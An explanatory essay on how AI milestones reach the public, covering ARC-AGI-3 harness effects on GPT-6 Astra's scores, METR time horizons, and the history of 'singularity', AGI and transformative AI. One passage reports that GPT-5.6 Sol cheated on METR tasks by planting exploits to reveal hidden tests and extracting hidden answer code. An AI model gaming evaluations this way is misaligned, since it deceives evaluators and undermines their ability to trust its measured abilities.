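# How AI capability milestones are described in public: hype, restraint and the word "singularity"

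## What a capability milestone is and how it reaches the public

In artificial intelligence, a capability milestone is a result that someone presents as showing that AI systems can do something they could not do before. The result may be a test score, a proof that settles an open problem in mathematics, or a piece of software that would have taken a professional a day to write. Whoever presents the result chooses the wording, so the same result can be reported as a plain figure in a table or as the start of a new era.

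Few people outside the field see the table of test results. A testing organisation or the developer produces the result, and the developer describes it in an announcement and a system card, the technical document that sets out a new model's tests and risks. An executive then talks about it to reporters, and an editor writes the headline. Health research reaches the public in a similar way, and several studies found that press releases tend to sensationalise the papers they announce, according to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025). For AI, Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that the press, scholars and policymakers tended to assume that AI products worked as advertised. They drew on 283 cases of failure from 2012 to 2021 and listed overstated and misrepresented capabilities among the types of failure. Their examples were products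 such as fraud detectors and tenant-screening tools, so they are relevant to how claims spread but hardly at all to what today's models can do.

Claims about a milestone come in four strengths:

1. A measurement reports what happened in a test: "scored X on test Y".
2. A capability claim reaches past the test to other tasks: "can do Z".
3. A trend claim concerns change over time: "is improving at this rate".
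4. A claim about the age concerns the world as a whole: "the singularity has begun".

The singularity is a supposed point at which AI-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for earlier models of the world to hold, and several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that it had arrived. An announcement can report a sound measurement and still make an unsupported claim about the era. An announcement is hype if it goes beyond the evidence available at the time, and whether it does depends on which of the four claims the speaker made.

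### Benchmark, harness, time horizon, recursive self-improvement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The percentage score reflects both the games solved and how many actions the system needs compared with a human baseline, so it is easy to misread as the share of games solved. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

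The harness is the software around a model during a test. It passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and it controls how much of the model's earlier reasoning stays available. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (a technique called compaction).

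A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of task. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection, which is mostly software work. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success at each task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The hours are human hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for five hours on end. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly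 five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system helps build a better successor, which does the same in turn. It comes in degrees. Engineers who write code with a model's help are already using AI to build AI, but Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

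### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to headline

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the same day ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for $18,817 on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The Standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, while the Provider Adapter score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none.

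ARC Prize uses the two numbers for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The foundation called the results "a major milestone worth celebrating" and a step change in what frontier models can do. It also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks), and that games with fixed rules and closed-ended goals do not represent the complexity of the real world.

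The opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, omits the first qualification. It says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the test has become too easy to tell better systems apart. The results table further down lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explains that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The post also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He was referring to the number of actions Astra needed, a comparison ARC Prize made on the Provider Adapter runs, and the quotation does not mention the harness either.

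OpenAI can fairly defend the 99.9% figure because its products use those settings, so it may well be closer to what a customer would get. But that doesn't justify the comparison with Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* established came from the Standard harness. Part of the gain attributed to the new model in the table therefore comes from the software around it. The like-for-like figures are 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for the new model, which is still an eightfold rise.

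The system card lacked some details. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini for *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the card did not give the number of test items for one internal test of hallucination (confident false statements). The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on 9 September, six days after the launch and nearly a week after the news stories, the company expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to what people intend. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

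Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then posted that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated". Information Age reproduced the line, which does not mention the harness. He was more careful with reporters. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports him saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", mainly because of Astra's ability to operate a computer rather than its results on the puzzle games. He left it to users to decide whether Astra counted as AGI, but closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

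News coverage picked up the closing line. The headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the words to the company, although the story makes clear that Brockman was stating a personal belief, and Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) named Brockman as the speaker but left out his hedge. The Next Web later admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat, and Fortune added the test conditions to its story a day late.

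The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave both scores and the reason for the difference on launch day. The other accounts could have done the same, since the details they dropped were true, short and public.

### What each stronger claim needs

Even a bare measurement means little without its conditions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score reflects a particular version of the model, its settings, the harness and the grading method, all of which tend to change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed when they revise a number. Forlini had found several revisions. In one, OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.9%. Both figures match scores in ARC Prize's table, where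 98.6% is the Provider Adapter score at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% is the score at "high", two settings lower. OpenAI says it reports the best result at any effort level.

Scoring rules can change a number much more than that. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score such attempts.

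| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the highest figure is far above 16 hours, the longest duration METR trusts its task collection to measure. A report that quotes only "270 hours" or "11 hours" leaves out that the figure depends on a scoring decision as much as on the model.

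METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review.

A capability claim generally requires evidence from outside a single test. Researchers use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent that scores 82% on a benchmark has not shown 82% of the ability the benchmark is meant to capture, because for several widely used benchmarks nobody has established how scores convert into ability. Claims about practical use need separate evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not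 compose* (2026) argues that even when a capability is well supported, the test result does not establish how the system will perform in the workplace.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, they seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and few of them penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. The measurements can still be right, but the claim that a model "can do a day's work" needs trials on messier tasks and at higher success rates.

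A low score on one harness is also weak evidence that a model cannot do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (successfully showing it). Sol's poor July score was in good part a failure of performance, which changing two settings fixed.

A trend requires measurements that are comparable over time, and these are hard to get. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend became steeper although no model had changed. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Individual estimates are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour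 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

Better evidence arrived in November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed some 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so the public cannot check much of the finding. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to verify. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contends that OpenAI's data on real internal work show far slower growth from June to October than extrapolations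 of METR's chart predict. Both findings can be true because they concern different companies and different kinds of work. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, with wide error bars, but does not yet support the broader claim that AI is improving twice as fast.

A claim that a new era has begun needs all of this and a definition of the era, because nobody can check the claim without knowing what would count against it. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age in comments about Astra that a high score cannot by itself establish that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. A steep trend cannot establish it either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's November findings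 puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could intervene. METR itself saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still contributes to research there mainly by assisting rather than through fully autonomous work. Even if a laboratory achieved a self-sustaining loop, it would remain unclear how soon life would change for people outside it, because companies would have to reorganise their work and people would have to decide when to trust the systems.

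## What "singularity" has meant since the 1950s

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops being defined, often because it has grown to infinity. The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

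Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The sentence does not mention computers or artificial minds. Von Neumann's published worry was also different. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) looked about 25 years ahead and argued that technological progress was heading for a crisis because the world had become too small and too poorly organised for it. His forecasting record was mixed. Ulam recalls that he guessed the course of the Second World War remarkably well, but thought another calamity extremely likely almost as soon as it ended. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* credits von Neumann with first conceiving of a point beyond which humanity can no longer predict or control technology, but much of that idea comes from later thinking rather than the one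 remark Ulam remembered.

### The main texts

The idea that machines would improve themselves has a separate history. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces part of it to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good then worked out a mechanism. In an early version (Good, 1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matched a baby at many times the expense, then one that matched the baby Newton for a little more money. People could then teach this machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

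Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the version that later writers quote. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not call this a singularity. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also expected it to rely on a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from positive and negative reinforcement, a guess that has held up well.

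Good also wrote that people would never have to invent anything after this machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers have tended to leave out this condition. Good himself omitted it when he restated the claim in his conclusions, and the philosopher David Chalmers ended his quotation of the passage just before it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, first in a 1983 opinion piece and then in an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he called this event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He quoted von Neumann's remark from Ulam's obituary of him, but noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge considered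 a superhuman mind essential to a singularity and thought that without one there would only be a glut of technical riches. He wrote that such a mind could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or improvements to human biology.

Vinge gave dates because a colleague, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought the forecast could fail if single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". His range runs to 2030, so the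 forecast has neither succeeded nor failed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He relied on exponential trends, and LessWrong's wiki entry on the term lists computer hardware, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans among the examples. It reports that projections of this kind led him to date the singularity to 2045. He expected human-level AI by 2030, about fifteen years earlier, whereas Vinge had wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. Kurzweil's version is also less about machines leaving people behind. *Irving John Good*, on organism.earth, summarises the book as a prediction that people will merge with their technology.

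Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the idea into an argument with numbered premises, so that a critic would have to say which one was false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

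1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning a disaster, a lack of desire to continue, or active prevention. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. His argument therefore claims much less than Good, Vinge or Kurzweil did. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040 but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He regarded software as the main bottleneck and wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

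The second premise depends on how people produce the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better system should follow quickly. Other methods don't lead to greater intelligence in this way. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses, and copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original.

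The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Recursive self-improvement would then continue forever, with every machine building a better successor, but intelligence would rise by only about 21% in total.

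### Three meanings that can come apart

By the time Chalmers wrote, "singularity" already covered several ideas. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School and advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
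| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict that future at all |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Smarter minds can make themselves or their successors smarter still | The process runs away and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099 assumes that the arrival of superhuman minds will not change those trends. The strong horizon claim rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion claim implies that progress would be far ahead of the trend by then. A speaker who cites Kurzweil's curves for the date, Good's mechanism for the cause and Vinge's horizon for the consequences is therefore combining claims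 that cannot all be true in their strong forms.

Each of the core claims can also be true without the others. Technology could go on accelerating for centuries with human designers and no superhuman mind, which is roughly what von Neumann seems to have had in mind. People's models of the future could fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war. And an intelligence explosion could be fairly predictable, because if Good's mechanism works, one can predict that it will continue until some resource runs out, and then ask which one.

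An explosion might also leave much of life unchanged. Chalmers restates the argument without relying on "intelligence", using one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another that people care about, such as the capacity to do science. An explosion in the first increases the second only if the two are correlated, which he finds more plausible for science than for the capacity to be happy. So AI research could explode while fields such as medicine or housing changed slowly, and people who use "singularity" to mean a transformation of everything would be right to say that it had not happened.

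Chalmers divides the meanings differently. In his loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, which merges two of Yudkowsky's schools. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word only for Good's intelligence explosion, which he treats as the core sense. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition from the Extropians, a futurist movement, who took the singularity to be the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Mathematicians call such a moment an inflection point. Live Science also calls the singularity an "inflection point", but means a threshold after which people can no longer predict or control technology. Under the Extropian definition, a claim that the singularity has arrived implies that progress will now slow, which is the opposite of what company heads mean.

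### Growth that reaches infinity in finite time

The strict sense comes from a simple equation for growth that feeds on itself:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as the level of technology, and dx/dt is its speed of growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^e, so the exponent e expresses the strength of the feedback. When e is 0, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially. When e is above 0, the growth rate rises as x rises. When e is below 0, each advance makes the next one harder and the growth rate falls.

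If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10% a year in every case. With e = 0, growth is exponential and x doubles about every 6.9 years. It grows without limit but never becomes infinite, and the curve has no singular point at which its behaviour changes.

With e = 1, 1/x falls at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, from 1 at the start to 0 after 10 years, so x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the number of years. The quantity reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

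Any positive e gives the same outcome, however small it is. For a start at x = 1, the date of the infinity is 1/(e·k), so weak feedback only postpones it:

| Year in which x reaches | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 69.3 | never |
| e = 0.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 50 | 100 |
| e = 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.99 | 10 |

No physical process can follow the last row to its end. With e = 1, the twenty-first doubling would take about two and a half minutes, and no chip factory, power station or laboratory can double its output in that time. Chalmers makes the more general point that if energy is finite, growth of this kind cannot continue indefinitely, whatever the other laws of physics are. After year 10 the formula gives meaningless negative numbers. The equation must therefore have stopped describing the process by year 10, but it does not forecast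 that anything will happen in that year. Because the equation contains no limits, it cannot be used to tell whether growth would stop early, at a few times the starting level, or continue until speed and intelligence were far beyond human capacity.

Computer speed gives a case with e = 1. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which assumes that AI researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole series ends after four years. At the time, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the article obsolete and no longer endorses the estimate.

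This "speed explosion" is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of designers takes two years of its own time to produce successors 10% more intelligent than itself. Starting from human level, 49 generations would reach 100 times human intelligence, Chalmers' example of a threshold for AI++. This takes 98 years if the designers always think at the same speed, but less than four if each generation is twice as fast as the last. If speed still doubles but the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the four years still contain an infinite number of generations, but intelligence rises by only about 21%. Much of the drama in the word "explosion" thus comes from an assumption about speed that Good's argument does not include.

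Yudkowsky himself later used language close to that of the equation. In the first section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he recast Good's claim as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Economists also use the idea. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which AI raises growth by taking over tasks that people used to do. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) reports the model's most extreme result, in which AI also automates the production of ideas and income per head becomes infinite in finite time. The reasoning resembles the equation with e above 0. The number of researchers limits how quickly new ideas arrive as long as people produce them, but once machines do, a richer economy can build more machines, which find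 more ideas and make the economy richer still.

A result like this shows what follows from a set of assumptions. Income cannot be infinite, so at least one assumption must fail before that point, and it would be useful to find out which fails first. Carvalho doubts that growth will take off at all if political institutions stay as they are. He describes a scenario in which AI and robots replace people, a small elite controls the economy and GDP shrinks. One advantage of the economists' version over the others is that statisticians already measure income per head, so people could see whether its growth was speeding up.

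### What an observer inside the process could see

People who say the singularity "has begun" are claiming to be living through it. How far anyone could check that claim depends on which meaning of "singularity" they intend.

Accelerating change is the sense of "singularity" that is easiest to observe and hardest to date. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any position on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. Feeling that we are at a critical point is therefore no evidence that we are. Seth's point holds mathematically because moving along an exponential curve has the same effect as changing the units on the vertical axis, so the curve has the same shape everywhere. Under Yudkowsky's core claim, change was already faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago. In that sense the singularity began in antiquity, and announcing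 that it has begun is true but tells readers nothing about the present.

It becomes informative if the speaker claims that the growth rate itself has risen and names the quantity. But feedback is hard to detect early on. In the table above, weak feedback (e = 0.1) shortens the first doubling from 6.9 years to 6.7, a difference far too small to show up in measurements as uncertain as METR's time horizons. The difference is obvious by the tenth doubling, but that comes fifty years after the start. A one-off rise in k, for instance from higher company spending, also looks like feedback for a while. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast on well-defined tasks is compatible with either explanation. Telling them apart would require checking whether the rate keeps rising as the models improve, after accounting for changes in spending and staff.

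Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on how it is measured. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the underlying ability is growing faster than ever. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version of it, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

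The horizon meaning raises a different difficulty because it concerns what people can predict. Its usual image comes from astrophysics. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* describes Vinge as comparing the moment to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", which confuses the singularity with the event horizon. In the standard picture, the singularity lies at the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. The event horizon is the edge, the boundary from behind which no light can reach the outside. A traveller could fall through the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing, because the forces there are weak. No local measurement would reveal the horizon either, since its position depends on whether light sent from there will ever escape.

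This is presumably part of the phrase's appeal for people who say that the world has changed although daily life has not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it in this way in 2025. The comparison lets a speaker claim that humanity has crossed a decisive line and explain why nobody noticed, but it would work equally well if no line existed. It also suggests that there is no way back, because nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can return. That follows from the theory of black holes, but the claim about AI would need a separate argument, since companies can halt training runs and governments can ban them. Vinge's argument was that competition would defeat any attempt to stop.

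A black hole's horizon is in the same place for every observer, but the limits of prediction depend on the forecaster and the question. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. He argues that a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win without knowing its moves. Vinge declared that the old models must be discarded, yet he predicted that minds beyond the singularity would communicate at very high bandwidth and would copy and merge parts of themselves. Five years later, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks debating with him on a mailing list whether such minds would be intelligible.

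A horizon claim, which says that the future becomes unpredictable past some point, can be tested if someone ties it to particular forecasts. For example, one could check whether two-year forecasts of AI progress made in 2024 had larger errors than those made in 2016. Larger errors would show a gradual loss of foresight but could hardly give a date when prediction fails. Surprise alone would not be enough evidence, because forecasters also fail when they are careless or when companies keep their results secret. Anyone who announces that prediction has become impossible and then describes the next ten years is also being inconsistent.

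Vinge listed signs that the singularity was approaching: automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades. He thought the arrival might surprise even the researchers responsible. The signs are therefore a poor guide to timing, since they would look much the same three years before the event, thirty years before it, or if it never came. Seth thinks people could identify a singularity only in hindsight.

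The intelligence explosion is the easiest sense of "singularity" for an observer to assess, because it specifies a mechanism: machines building better machines. But accounts differ on when it starts. For Good, it cannot begin until an ultraintelligent machine exists. Chalmers notes that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level, as long as it can build a better version of itself. If any help from tools counts, the explosion started long ago. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as the compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions.

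Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the loop into AI that improves software, AI that improves chip design, and AI that improves chip production. Software improvements take effect soonest because the only delay is training a new model. Production improvements take longest because they require new factories. An explosion confined to software might therefore be well under way inside a company while chip supply grew at its usual pace. People outside would see better models but could tell little about how much of the improvement came from AI. The company would know more because it could measure how much each model had contributed to its successor.

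Even complete access to such records would not settle the matter. If they showed a gain of 10% from one generation to the next, that could be the start of a series in which every gain is 10%, or of the series that stops at 21%. The two differ from the second generation on, but only by a few percentage points, and present methods of measurement are much too crude to detect that. The claim that the intelligence explosion has begun is therefore partly a prediction about returns that nobody has yet seen.

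## Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence: what each term commits a speaker to

Besides "singularity", announcements and forecasts use four terms for very advanced AI: transformative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and "powerful AI". Many speakers treat them as near-synonyms. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Korinek (2025) described transformative AI as "more or less what some people call AGI or powerful AI". He also predicted that if AGI arrived, its full effect would take several years to appear in growth rates, partly because robots would lag behind. By his own forecast, then, the world could have AGI for years before AI transformed the economy.

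One of these terms can apply when another doesn't, because they describe different things. AGI, superintelligence and powerful AI describe what a system can do. Transformative AI describes an effect on the world. Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion describe a process by which AI progress comes about.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In his rough version, it is AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky thought that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. A system meets it if it fits any one of three descriptions:

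1. It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
2. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, without help and at roughly the cost of a human worker.
3. It is itself the main driver, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The first two descriptions concern what a system could do, so a system could meet them before anyone had lost a job. Karnofsky conceded that neither his rough definition nor his detailed one strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. So a speaker who says "transformative AI is here" may mean that the economy has changed, or only that a system that could change it exists.

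The size of the change is also easy to misjudge, because "transformative" is an ordinary business word. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House writing that AI was already transforming finance, the world or American life. They proposed three grades, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Each requires "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources of its time. Abolishing electricity, for instance, would now very likely cost many lives, because hospitals and trade depend on it.

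| Grade | Change that the AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | All of this, and a radical shift in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

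Only the top grade in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme matches Karnofsky's threshold. Someone who compares AI to electricity is calling it transformative in their sense, but is claiming much less than Karnofsky meant. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* aims largely to prevent this confusion. It stresses the "extremely large magnitude" of the change and accepts that others legitimately use similar words for smaller changes.

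Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define every grade by potential, because nobody can be sure in advance what a technology will do. People can therefore use the term before any change has happened, but calling a system transformative is then a forecast. There is little historical basis for such forecasts at the top grade, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone could find no single technology that had clearly caused a change on that scale by itself. They attribute the two revolutions to clusters of technologies interacting with other changes in society.

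In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests setting the threshold at the point where AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The first is an ability and the other two are effects. Observers could confirm the effects from statistics, but they could observe the ability directly only if AI took over, which hopefully will never happen.

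### AGI

OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must work largely on its own and be better than people, not just as good, at most paid work. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Although the definition refers to economic value, it concerns ability, so a system could meet it before replacing any workers.

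OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. A brilliant system that needed constant supervision might meet this definition but not the charter's. The choice of wording had practical importance for OpenAI because its contract with Microsoft contained a clause that depended on what counted as AGI.

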